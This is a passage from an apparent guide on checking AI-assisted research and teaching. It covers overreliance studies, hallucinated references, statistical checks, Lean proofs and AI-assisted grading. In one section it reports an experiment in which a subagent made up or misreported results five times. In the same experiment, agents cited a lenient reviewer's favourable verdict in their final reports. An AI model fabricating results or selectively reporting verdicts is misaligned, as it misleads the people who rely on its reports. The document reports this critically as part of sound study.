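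Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against what they stand to gain. Reading an argument for an answer to a law school question takes about as much effort as working out the answer, so the explanation doesn't make checking easier. The team looked for a task in which an explanation would.

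Participants had to pick the correct exit from a maze with four possible exits. An AI suggested an exit and was right 80 per cent of the time. Some participants also saw its route highlighted on the maze, and when the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall. In the first study, with 340 people, the highlighted route reduced overreliance in the hardest mazes, which were 50 squares wide. It made no clear difference in mazes 10 or 25 squares wide, although the researchers had predicted a reduction in the 25-square mazes too.

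In the second study, people got the route as a list of directions ("left, up, right") and had to trace it themselves. They accepted more wrong exits than people with the highlighted route, and about as many as people with no explanation. In the third study, the route turned blue after it crossed a wall, and nobody accepted a wrong exit. Only 15 people saw this version, and the team describes the study as exploratory. In the fourth study, paying people 50 cents instead of one cent for each correct maze also reduced overreliance, which fits the rule, since a mistake then cost them more.

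These results support the idea that an explanation helps only if it makes the AI's output easier to check. But that idea is incomplete, because it implies that a useless explanation would leave people's reliance unchanged, and Bansal's explanations increased it. People seem to find an explanation persuasive even when it doesn't help them check.

An explanation can also speed up a decision without making it better informed. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 members of the public to judge facts that an AI had supposedly extracted from articles about threatened animals. About 30 per cent of the facts were wrong. One group had the full article, another had the three most relevant paragraphs, and the third had another AI's explanation. The last two rows of the table are estimates based on the averages that Irons and colleagues report.

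| | Full article | Three paragraphs | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per answer | 46 s | 33 s | 25 s |
| Overall accuracy | 86% | 83% | 81% |
| Right answers accepted | 91% | 84% | 98% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 26% | 19% | 60% |

The differences in overall accuracy could be due to chance, but the groups made very different kinds of mistakes. People with an AI explanation were fastest and accepted more than twice as many wrong answers as people with the full article. People with three paragraphs also saved time, but their main mistake was rejecting right answers. In a research dataset that is usually the less harmful mistake, because only rejected answers get a second look.

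The comparison is somewhat unfair to AI explanations, because the researchers told participants that the second AI would check the answer but instructed it to justify the answer. An AI told to look for errors might do better. The short extracts also had limits. When answers listed or summarised several points, people with the full article were significantly more accurate than those with the explanation. They also scored higher than people with the three-paragraph extracts, though that difference could be due to chance.

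A useful explanation therefore has to give people something they can check, and the check has to come out differently when the answer is wrong. The maze route did both, since anyone could see whether it crossed a wall. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok, 2023) argues that most tasks don't allow such easy verification, whatever form the explanation takes. The student could check "the test assumes that pupils are independent; see the column of school names" against her data, but "the test is valid because the sample is large" gives her nothing to look up.

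### Sources and contradictions

Links to sources give people a way to check an AI's answers. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people eight factual questions that most of the public gets wrong. The AI answered half of them correctly. Its answers came with or without an explanation, and with or without three links. Participants were not supposed to search elsewhere.

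| Share who agreed with the AI | Answer only | With explanation | With sources | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 67% | 78% | 73% | 80% |
| AI wrong | 78% | 83% | 68% | 77% |

Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answers, whether right or wrong, as in Bansal's study. Sources made people more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones. The benefit was modest, partly because 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link. When the AI was wrong and sources were available, people who opened one answered correctly 37 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for people who opened none. Those who opened a source may have been more careful anyway, and they still answered wrongly most of the time.

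In the real conversations that Biswas and Lin examined, chatbots seldom included links, which save the user a search. Answers that appealed to research or experts were hardly more likely than others to include one.

Contradictions take even less effort to check for, because the user needs only the answer itself. Three of the 12 explanations that Kim's team used for wrong answers contradicted themselves. According to one, more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but it also gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent. People still accepted 70 per cent of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83 per cent of those with consistent ones. The team did not assign contradictions at random, so the questions may account for some of the difference.

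Users can also look for contradictions between answers. In a smaller study by the same team, 16 people used ChatGPT to answer questions, then tried again with follow-up prompts, such as asking it to explain why it might be wrong. They corrected only three of 47 answers, but their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in eight. One of Viana's students put the same question to several models and compared the results, which takes a few seconds of typing. If the answers disagree, at least one must be wrong, so she knows where to look. She learns less if they agree, because the models may share the same mistake.

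### Letting software choose what to check

Verification tools can help people check AI outputs. *VArify* (2026) presents a system that first shows food scientists an overview of an AI's answer, then lets them open the evidence behind any part that looks doubtful. The paper leaves open whether this reduces the effort of checking or only moves it elsewhere.

Software can flag suspicious references. *HALLMARK* (2026), which tests such tools, found that one relying only on DOIs, the permanent identifiers of published articles, caught 57 per cent of the easiest fakes but only 12 and 9 per cent in the two harder groups. Checkers built on language models cost roughly a hundred times as much as rule-based ones, but still only cents per reference, so for a single thesis the time spent on false alarms matters more than the price.

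When fake references are rare, most of a checker's flags are false alarms. Suppose a checker flags 90 per cent of fake references and 5 per cent of genuine ones. If 30 per cent of the references are fake, 89 per cent of its flags will be correct, but if only 2 per cent are fake, 27 per cent will be. *HALLMARK* concludes that language-model checkers are worth using only where fake references are common or where a person reviews the flags.

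The student can be that person. With 40 references and a 2 per cent error rate, this checker would flag about three. Looking those up would take her eight minutes instead of two hours, and the chance that a false reference remained would be about 11 per cent, compared with 4 per cent if she checked all 40 herself. If each remaining fake counts as ten hours, the expected total time falls from 2.4 hours to 1.3. More than a quarter of the flagged references would be false, so she would also have less reason to stop paying attention. But if the checker caught only a tenth of the fakes, as the DOI tool did with the harder ones, the chance of a false reference remaining would be about 52 per cent, hardly better than not checking.

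## Checking AI-assisted research: references, analyses and proofs

Software can do much of the work of checking references, because a reference either exists or it doesn't. An analysis is harder to check, because it can answer the wrong question even when the code runs without errors. A proof can take specialists months to read, and even when a computer has checked it, someone has to establish exactly what it checked.

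### Counting references to papers that don't exist

*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. The papers came from PubMed Central, an archive of journal articles, and from arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, where researchers post work before peer review.

The team's software looked for the title of each reference in an index built from two large academic catalogues, and found 95.1 per cent of them. A language model then removed entries that were not academic works and corrected titles the software had misread, which left 1.54 per cent without a match. The team then searched Google Scholar for those.

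A reference without a match isn't necessarily fake, since catalogues have gaps and software misreads titles. These failures occurred at a fairly steady rate until ChatGPT came out in late 2022, so the team treated that rate as a baseline and counted only the excess. If 1 per cent of references had no match before and 1.4 per cent have none now, then 100,000 references contain about 400 hallucinated ones and 1,000 that would have gone unmatched anyway. The method estimates how many fakes there are without identifying them, so it can't show that a particular author cited one.

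| August 2025 | Hallucinated share of references | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 |

Assuming these trends continued to December, the team estimated that there were 146,932 hallucinated references in 2025. They call this conservative because they tolerated misspellings when matching references and counted a reference as hallucinated only if its title doesn't exist. They also accepted a title if Google Scholar showed several papers citing it, so a fake that had spread between bibliographies could have passed as real. But anything besides hallucination that made references harder to match after 2022 would inflate the estimate. Hallucination is still the most plausible main cause, because the rate was higher in fields and papers whose writing showed more signs of AI use.

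Most affected papers contain only a few fake references. On arXiv, the share of papers in which up to a tenth of the references had no match rose by 3.6 percentage points, compared with 0.1 points for papers in which at least half had no match. An editor therefore can't rely on the bibliography as a whole looking suspicious.

Peer reviewers also miss fabricated references. GPTZero, a company that makes AI-detection software, found 100 of them in 53 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine learning conference. Those papers were about 1 per cent of the papers accepted, and three to five reviewers had read each one. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues point out in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) that the reviewers weren't necessarily careless, because NeurIPS tells them to examine the core arguments but not to verify every line. In another audit, cited by Zhao and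 colleagues, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe reported about 300 papers with fabricated references at conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL).

Moderators at arXiv reject a disproportionate share of papers with hallucinated references, but Zhao's team estimates that 78.8 per cent of these references still get through. The team also traced 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references to their journal versions and found that 85.3 per cent of the hallucinated references remained. Any penalties or disclosure rules that arXiv, ACL and the machine learning conference ICLR adopt will depend on someone finding the fake references first.

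### Existence, details and support

To check that a work exists, the student should open it on the publisher's website or in a library. A title in search results isn't enough, because Google Scholar also lists works found only in other papers' bibliographies. Zhao's team found a growing number of these entries that they couldn't link to any real publication.

She then compares the authors, title, year and journal in her bibliography with those on the work itself, because 27 of the 100 fake NeurIPS references mixed real details with false ones. She should also follow the DOI, because a fake reference can carry the DOI of a different article.

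Software can do most of this checking, but it can't yet reliably tell whether a real article supports the claim it is cited for. Zhao and colleagues believe that such unsupported claims are more common than non-existent titles, and their figure of 146,932 doesn't include them.

Suppose the student's draft says that a reading programme raised test scores in secondary schools, and cites a real article. She should find the sentence or table that supports this and note the page number. Then she checks her claim against who took part, what the researchers measured, and whether they claim a cause or only an association. If the pupils were seven years old, the reference doesn't support her sentence, even though her bibliography entry is correct. If the passage only cites an earlier study, she has to open that study too. An AI can help her find the passage, but she should read it in the article itself,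 since the model may misquote it. This takes much longer than a catalogue search, so she should start with the claims her argument depends on.

### Re-running, known answers and rebuilding

The first step in checking an analysis is to rerun the code from the raw data in an empty folder. This shows whether the numbers in the text come from that code and those data. It also reveals a table left over from an earlier version, or a correction that someone made by hand and forgot. The student should also count the rows after every step. If the schools' lists contain 1,900 pupils and the data file has 2,040 rows, she has to find out where the other 140 came from.

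A faulty method produces the same wrong table every time, so she also needs to try it on data where she knows the answer. She can pick 20 of the 40 schools at random and pretend that those had the reading programme, ignoring which ones really did. Any difference between the two halves is then due to chance. If she does this 100 times, a valid test at the usual 5 per cent level should report a significant effect about five times.

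The code she got from the AI would do far worse. Suppose the correlation between the scores of pupils in the same school is 0.1. With 47.5 pupils per school, the variance of the estimated effect is 1 + 46.5 × 0.1 = 5.65 times what the code calculates. The true standard error is the square root of that, or about 2.38, times the one in her table. The code reports an effect as significant when it is at least 1.96 of the code's standard errors from zero, which is 1.96/2.38 = 0.82 true standard errors. Chance alone produces an effect at least that large about 41 per cent of the time.

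So in 100 trials she would see about 41 significant effects of a programme that those schools had not been chosen for. She could notice that something was wrong without having heard of clustered data. But she has to pick whole schools at random, because whole schools adopted the programme. If she picked individual pupils instead, she would split pupils from the same school between groups, and the faulty code would pass.

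She can also add five points to the score of every pupil in the schools that actually had the programme and check that the estimated effect rises by five. If it falls by five, the code has swapped the groups, and if it rises by less, some pupils are probably matched to the wrong school. The faulty code would pass this test, because it estimates the effect correctly and gets only the uncertainty wrong.

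The most demanding check is having a second person rebuild the key result. The student gives a colleague the raw data and a written description of the question, but not her code or her answer. If the colleague gets a different result, either one of them has made a mistake or the description left a choice open, and she needs to know about either problem. If each independently had a 10 per cent chance of choosing an invalid test, both would do so only 1 per cent of the time. Agreement is weaker evidence if they used the same language model, since they may share its mistake.

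Silva de Freitas, Alves and colleagues (2026), in *A Grey Literature Review of Graduate Students' Research Practices and Skills*, analysed 54 Reddit discussions about using language models in computing research. Some graduate students said they wrote the code that determines whether the results are correct and left routine code to the AI. Some compared answers from several models. Others thought it acceptable to delegate a task only if they could have done it themselves and could verify the result. This last rule prevents beginners from delegating the tasks they most want help with.

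People in these discussions mostly objected to accepting AI output without inspecting it, not to using AI. One described a bibliography in which four of the ten sources didn't exist. These accounts are anonymous, and people who discuss their research habits on Reddit may be more careful than those who don't, or may just say they are. A few students with dyslexia or attention deficit hyperactivity disorder said AI made research work accessible to them, which a supervisor should consider before banning it.

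### What expert reviewers saw in two AI-written papers

An analysis can pass all of these checks and still not answer the research question. Kirgis and colleagues give an example from their own field, AI research. They found two teams that had submitted papers to NeurIPS 2026 but not yet made them public, and gave each team's central question to an AI agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. The agents had to write papers good enough for a top conference. They had six days, $3,000 for calls to the model, and further credit for experiments.

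One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was about how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables is given data that differ from the data it was built for. Neither paper was public, so the agents couldn't look up the answers.

The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, fixed crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments. People stepped in only for matters such as a software bug, a deadline extension and a request for clearer writing. One agent's code included a single script that reproduced every result. Five times, a subagent (a helper assigned work by the main agent) made up or misreported a result. The main agent found the problem each time because it had been instructed to double-check.

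Members of the two original teams then graded the papers as if reviewing them for the conference. On a scale from 1 to 6, the paper on personas got a 2 and the other got a 1, which are both clear rejections.

David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute, who reviewed the paper on personas, called the choice of experiments and methods "bizarre, and hard to understand". The traits the agent studied looked hand-picked, one of its measures was potentially circular, and the agent gave little justification for its small training dataset. Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto saw a logical error in the other paper. The agent had tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could work. Nguyen called that "a huge leap". Both reviewers also found the writing so dense that they struggled to tell what mattered.

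Re-running the script would not have revealed these problems, because the numbers were right. A second person who rebuilt the results from the agent's description would have reproduced the hand-picked traits too. The reviewers saw the problems because they had spent months on the same questions and knew which choices needed defending. They did praise the agents' literature reviews and said the agents' first ideas resembled their own.

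AI reviewers did find many of the same faults. The agents had to send their drafts to several of them, including one that saw only the finished paper and never recommended acceptance. But the serious objections were mixed with minor ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. One more lenient outside tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited its verdict in their final reports. A student who asks an AI to criticise her analysis may face the same difficulty, because the objection that invalidates her thesis could be seventh in a list of 12, and she needs to recognise it. Both papers in this experiment were bad, so it doesn't show whether the AI reviewers would have recognised a good one.

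Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. They may also have preferred their own way of answering the question. The core team discloses that it includes people known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. When the team repeated the experiment on one of the questions with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, they saw most of the same failures, although this agent tested its method on real-world data that had changed over time or between settings. Later models may well do better. More time or money alone probably wouldn't have helped Opus 4.8, since both of its runs ended with more than half of the budget for model calls unspent.

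### OpenAI's 722 mathematics manuscripts

A computer can check a proof, which might make AI-assisted mathematics safer than other AI-assisted research. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of related results. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, and an average result took computing power equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

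OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, a day after releasing them in a batch of 722. The error invalidated an argument in one and undermined a construction that the other two relied on, as Retraction Watch reports in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The company revised another 14 to fix problems with proofs, hypotheses, statements and citations, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. At least 17 of the 722 manuscripts, or 2.4 per cent, therefore had problems, and there may be more because nobody could have read them all in a day. The withdrawals also suggest that manuscripts others build on should be checked first, because mistakes in them do more damage.

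So far, independent checking has produced more corrections than confirmations. The most famous claims include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central open problem about which computing tasks are hard to solve even approximately. In October, International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reported that mathematicians had not confirmed these claims, and that major results usually take months or years to review. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the manuscripts to be right or fixable but some to contain errors, possibly serious ones, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve, which outsiders would need to estimate how reliable it is.

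Sutherland worries mainly about the results that have no formal proof. About 42 per cent of the main results have one, written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument.

### What a Lean proof establishes

When Lean accepts a proof, it confirms that the proof establishes a particular statement written in Lean. A person has to judge whether that statement is a correct translation of the theorem in the paper. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* explains that a mistake in the translation causes no error message, and the result is a true theorem about something else.

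For example, the twin prime conjecture is that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two. Someone might translate it as "for every number N, there are primes p and q above N that differ by at most two". This version allows p and q to be the same prime, so it means only that there are infinitely many primes, which Euclid proved. Lean would correctly accept a proof of this version, but the twin prime conjecture would still be open.

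An outside check therefore begins by compiling the proof on a clean computer. The checker searches it for "sorry", which Lean users write in place of a missing proof, and lists the axioms it assumes, because an extra axiom could assume what needs proving. She then compares the formal statement, including every definition it relies on, with the theorem in the paper. This last step requires a mathematician, but it is usually far less work than reading the whole proof. Even so, such checks don't always happen quickly. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, with a Lean proof that anyone could download. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) notes that by 20 September there was no sign that anyone outside the company had announced a check of this kind.

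Even when a theorem is stated faithfully in Lean, a formal proof of it doesn't show that the written proof is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, demonstrate this with a simple exercise, which is to prove that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave ChatGPT a wrong proof, which factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked it to write that argument in Lean. At x = 0 this product is −1, while the original expression is 1. ChatGPT used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), without saying so, and Lean accepted this corrected proof.

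The same team compared OpenAI's paper on the Navier–Stokes problem with its Lean proof and found differences. In one lemma, the paper bounds a function using four extra derivatives, while the Lean proof needs five. Elsewhere, the Lean proof establishes a different bound by a different argument. The extra derivative doesn't affect the final theorem, at least as it is stated in Lean, because the Lean proof reaches it using the weaker bound. But no computer has verified the paper's stronger version of the lemma, so a mathematician who used that version in her own work couldn't rely on the Lean proof to support it.

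Bastounis and colleagues don't claim the written proof is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*.

The team also argues that translating mathematics faithfully into Lean is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. That claim is about a method that would work for every possible text, so a person can still compare one lemma with its Lean version, as the team did. They describe this work as delicate and very time-consuming, and they used ChatGPT to point out discrepancies, which they then examined by hand. This seems a good use of AI, because a person can easily confirm each reported discrepancy by looking at two formulas, though a report of no discrepancies is weaker evidence that the translation is faithful.

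A check in Lean also doesn't establish whether a result is new or important, as Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* points out. And outsiders can't check a proof until it is released. In late October, OpenAI said its model had solved part of another famous problem, about the mathematical foundations of particle physics, but it withheld the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists examined it.

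### Illusions of understanding

If the Navier–Stokes proof is correct, mathematicians know something new, though they may not understand it. In *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), James Maynard of Oxford told NPR that it had been "very difficult to really extract any human understanding" from the 166-page manuscript.

In *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (2024), the anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist M. J. Crockett warn that scientists who trust AI too readily can come to believe they understand more than they do. Scientists hope to use AI for tasks such as summarising the literature, analysing data, standing in for human participants and reviewing papers. In each role, they hope it will overcome a human limitation, such as bias or lack of time. Messeri and Crockett argue that this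 hope makes scientists too ready to trust it.

They expect this to happen partly because people mistake knowledge they can get from others for their own. A scientist with an accurate AI prediction may think she can explain the phenomenon, which they call an illusion of explanatory depth. The doctoral student had a version of this illusion when she thought that having a tidy table meant she understood her data.

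Scientists may also believe that they are exploring every promising hypothesis when they are exploring only those that AI can help to test. Messeri and Crockett call this an illusion of exploratory breadth. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026) found some evidence of such narrowing, reporting in *Nature* that AI tools increase individual scientists' impact but shrink the range of topics that science covers.

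The remaining illusion is that AI has no point of view, which Zhao's audit gives a reason to doubt. Real scientists named in hallucinated references had published 68.8 per cent more papers than those named in comparable real references. In papers with hallucinated references, the real references also tended to be by prominent authors, and AI had probably suggested some of those too. A student who lets AI choose her reading may therefore get a narrower view of her field than she realises, even if every reference is real.

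Messeri and Crockett fear that if the questions and methods that suit AI crowd out the others, scientists will produce more and understand less. One reply is that trusting an AI is no different from trusting a colleague, because scientists have always depended on work they can't check. The philosopher John Hardwig argued in 1985 that no single member of a large physics collaboration may be able to justify its whole result. The comparison is partly fair, but in such a collaboration each part usually has somebody who understands it and can answer questions about it, whereas nobody could do this for the student's analysis.

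Others might reply that Messeri and Crockett's warning is a prediction, and that they didn't test whether scientists overestimate their understanding. The reaction to the Navier–Stokes proof is some evidence against the prediction, because Maynard and his colleagues said openly that they didn't understand the proof. But they are among the best mathematicians in the world and were reading a proof in their own subject. Someone who assumed that the Lean proof verified every line of the paper would have had the false confidence that Messeri and Crockett describe.

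Mathematicians may also come to understand a proof later. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University told NPR that the proof could help to advance the field after some serious rewriting. AI also doesn't always narrow the range of questions. Some questions in the October release were very specific or went against what experts believed. Several mathematicians doubted that anyone at OpenAI had thought of them and, according to Infobae, suggested that the model had generated them itself.

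A supervisor can test for an illusion of explanatory depth in a single student. In 2002, the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips, write out step by step how they worked, and then rate themselves again. The ratings fell because people discovered gaps in their understanding as they wrote. The doctoral student could do the same with her analysis, without AI. She would probably get stuck explaining why 1,900 pupils in 40 schools should count as 1,900 independent observations.

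## Setting coursework and grading with AI

A supervisor can ask one doctoral student to explain her analysis from memory. A teacher with 60 students has to set coursework that requires this explanation, then mark it all, perhaps with an AI suggesting the marks. Teachers therefore have to protect their own judgement as well as their students'.

### Four kinds of student reliance

*Four Types of LLM Reliance and Their Predictors Among Undergraduate Writers* (Hossain, 2026) surveyed 382 undergraduates at an American university. About 34 per cent were "strategic" users, who decide deliberately what to use AI for and evaluate its output. Another 30 per cent were "dialogic" users, who may use AI heavily but still do their own thinking, and 31 per cent were "instrumental" users. Only 4.5 per cent were "dependent", meaning that AI took over their thinking. The true share of dependent students may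 be higher, because the students described themselves.

Strategic users reported the worst outcomes. Hossain attributes this to the wording of the questions, which took the form "I use generative AI tools to achieve X", so a student who achieved X without AI got a low score. A course survey about how much the AI helped has the same flaw, and would give the highest scores to the coursework that made students most dependent on AI. To compare coursework designs, a teacher needs results from tests taken without AI.

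### Choosing a coursework design

In Bastani's school trial, a chatbot that gave hints avoided the loss that a plain chatbot caused on an unassisted exam, but students who used it scored no higher than those who had only books and notes. *Chat-Based Support Alone May Not Be Enough* (2026) reports a similar result from a course on mathematical proof, with a chatbot called GPTutor (not the GPT Tutor of the school trial). One group of students got access two homework assignments before the other. They scored 2.7 points higher on those assignments, but the groups didn't differ reliably on either of the next two midterm exams.

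Contractor and Reyes also survey earlier experiments. In one, students with ChatGPT or a tutor called Iris did better on an exercise but learned no more than the control group, as measured by a supervised test without AI. Another found gains of 0.24 standard deviations on an unassisted English test and 0.21 on the school's regular exam.

Hints also differ in quality. *Thinking Is Not Writing* (2026) randomly assigns students to one of two chatbots, neither of which may write or rewrite their essays. One asks structured Socratic questions, and the other gives general tutoring from a single prompt. This comparison can show which kind of help works better, but not whether students would learn more without a chatbot.

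Teachers can also require students to try the work before opening the AI, so that they have their own answers to compare with the AI's. In *Are LLM-based Chatbots Good Enough to Support Computer Science Students* (2026), one group of master's students took a multiple-choice test first without GPT-4o's answers, then with them. This design shows how many students change their answers, but not whether trying first helps them learn.

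The argument for alternating work with and without AI comes from Bainbridge, who wanted operators to regularly take control by hand, and from experiments in which missed practice seems to have lowered scores. A teacher could have students do every third problem sheet in class without AI, and would then also notice if their unassisted scores began to fall.

Students practise checking directly when an assignment asks them to find errors in AI output. *Enhancing graduate students' evaluative skills through AI-supported collaborative marking* reports that graduate students who marked work with an AI were more accurate and consistent than students alone or the AI alone. But they had the AI's help while marking, so the result doesn't show that they became better at judging work without it. An error-finding assignment should include correct passages, because otherwise a student could score full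 marks by rejecting everything.

In an oral examination, students have to defend what they submitted. One of the Reddit discussions that Silva de Freitas and colleagues collected mentions a university that now requires one at the end of the degree. Kosmyna's finding that students remembered little of the essays they wrote with ChatGPT suggests that a few questions could help show how much a student relied on it. Students who expect to answer questions also have a reason to understand their own work.

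ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude now have study modes meant to guide students through a problem. Mashable reviewed all three in September 2025, but a reviewer's impressions don't measure what students can do afterwards. The closest trial tested LearnLM, a Google model trained for teaching, whose abilities Google has since built into Gemini. Human tutors vetted every message in that trial, whereas a student at home can leave the study mode and ask an ordinary chatbot for the answer.

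| Design | Closest evidence | Did it measure results without AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Hints and other chatbot tutoring | School and course trials | Yes; exam scores often no better than without AI |
| Attempt before AI | Changed answers on a multiple-choice test | No |
| Alternating with and without AI | Bainbridge's argument, experiments on missed practice | Only indirectly |
| Finding errors in AI output | More accurate marking with AI | No |
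| Oral examination | Poor memory of essays written with ChatGPT | Only indirectly |
| Commercial study modes | Press reviews, LearnLM trial with human tutors | Only with human tutors supervising |

### One assignment, from brief to oral check

Suppose the doctoral student's supervisor uses her data in a research methods course. The supervisor asks 60 students to determine whether the reading programme raised test scores, and allows them to use AI only in the second step.

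The teacher begins in class, without AI. Students read how the 40 schools came to adopt the programme, look at a few rows of the data, and have 20 minutes to write down what they would compare and what could make the comparison misleading. A student who mentions that whole schools adopted the programme already knows what to look for. If a student doesn't mention this but later writes about clustered data, the teacher knows she got the idea from the AI, a book or a classmate, and that he needs to check whether she understood it.

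At home, students ask an AI for the analysis and decide whether to accept it. They hand in one page with the result, three checks they made, and what each check would have shown if the analysis had been wrong. Students who only reran the code will struggle with the last part. It is easier for a student who tested the code on a made-up programme, assigned to randomly chosen schools in the data, because she can explain that finding an effect would have suggested a mistake.

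Back in class, everyone gets the same AI-written report with ten marked statements, five right and five wrong. One wrong statement claims that the test is valid because the sample is large. Another cites a real article about seven-year-olds as evidence about secondary schools. Students have the data, their textbook and 40 minutes. The teacher counts how many wrong statements each student rejects, and how many right ones they reject by mistake. Five errors give only a rough score for one student, but if 50 of the 60 students miss the same error, the teacher knows what to teach next.

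The oral check takes ten minutes, and he asks everybody the same questions:

- Show me in the data why these pupils aren't independent.
- What would you change if a lottery had chosen individual pupils within each school?
- What result would have made you reject the AI's analysis?

The lottery question is hard to answer by memorising the report. A student who has only learned that "the analysis must allow for schools" will probably keep the same correction. A student who understands the correction will say that it was needed because whole schools adopted the programme, and that with a lottery she could compare pupils within each school.

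| What the teacher sees | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Mentions schools at the start, then accepts the faulty claim in the report | She has the knowledge but doesn't use it on work that looks finished |
| Misses schools at the start, hands in a good page, can't answer the lottery question | The AI supplied an answer that she can't defend |
| Misses schools at the start, then finds the error and explains it | She learned it during the assignment |
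| Finds the errors but says little in the oral check | The format may be the obstacle, so he should offer another one |

The oral checks take ten hours for the whole class. Checking 20 students picked at random would take just over three, and the others would still have to prepare because they might have been picked. Sampling was a poor way to remove false references because it left those outside the sample in place. If the oral check counts towards the grade, everyone should take it. The assignment as a whole is untested, and a teacher who adopts it should compare the class's unassisted exam results with those of an earlier class.

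### When AI gives a student access

Some students with disabilities depend on AI for access, as a few did in Silva de Freitas's review. If they have to take a test without it, the result could reflect the disability as well as the skill. A teacher can avoid this by deciding which skill each step is meant to test and allowing any help that doesn't replace that skill.

In the error-finding step, a student with dyslexia could have software read the report aloud. Having a chatbot rephrase the report is riskier, because it might correct an error or point it out. A student who has trouble organising a long task could have an AI divide the 40 minutes into stages before she sees the statements. If the course is meant to teach students to read dense articles, a summary would replace the practice they need, so the teacher has to find help that leaves the reading to the students.

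Silva de Freitas and colleagues suggest that mandatory oral assessment may need accommodations too. A teacher could show students the questions a few minutes beforehand, allow notes and extra time, or let them write their answers under supervision. If he offers these options to everyone, nobody has to disclose a disability to use them. The review's evidence on access comes from a few anonymous comments, so a teacher should ask his own students what they need.

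### Do teachers correct a wrong AI mark?

Teachers who review AI marks can defer to them just as students defer to AI answers. In *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026), 1,339 Greek teachers saw a piece of student work in their own subject with a suggested mark of 5 out of 10. Some saw work that deserved 8, and others saw work that deserved 2. A checklist stated which of the student's five answers were correct, so the fair mark was easy to work out. The researchers told each teacher, at random, that the 5 came from either a colleague or an AI.

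| Average distance from the fair mark | Colleague's suggestion | AI's suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Work deserved 8 | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| Work deserved 2 | 1.93 | 1.81 |

When the suggested mark was too low, teachers left more of the error uncorrected if they thought the mark came from an AI. The paper reports that the remaining error was 22 per cent larger, after adjusting for differences between the teachers in a statistical model. The unadjusted averages differ by 0.2 of a mark, or 14 per cent. When the suggested mark was too high, thinking it came from an AI made no reliable difference.

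The paper says teachers corrected the generous marks well, but the table doesn't support that. On average they ended up further from the fair mark on the weak work, whether an AI or a colleague had suggested the 5. They were as willing to correct an AI as a colleague, but didn't correct either very well.

Every teacher saw a suggested mark, so the experiment can't show how far the suggestion moved them. Some might have given the weak work more than 2 without any suggestion, as credit for effort or because they knew students with difficult lives. Teachers who saw the AI's harsh mark moved, on average, at most about halfway from 8 to 5.

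Why the AI label mattered is unclear. Megalokonomou told PsyPost that teachers' distrust of AI "didn't make them more vigilant" (Dolan, 2026, *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*). The paper attributes most of the effect to teachers believing the AI was more competent than a colleague, yet it also says that they rated the AI as less competent. The teachers gave those ratings after marking the work, so the marks may have influenced the ratings. The effect was clearest among younger teachers and those more confident with technology, but the differences between groups are uncertain.

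Ordinary marking has no checklist, and an AI's errors may be hard to see. Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students' essays higher than humans* describes a study in which AI and human marks matched fairly well on average, but the AI predicted the marks of individual essays poorly. A department's AI could therefore get the class average right while giving many students the wrong mark.

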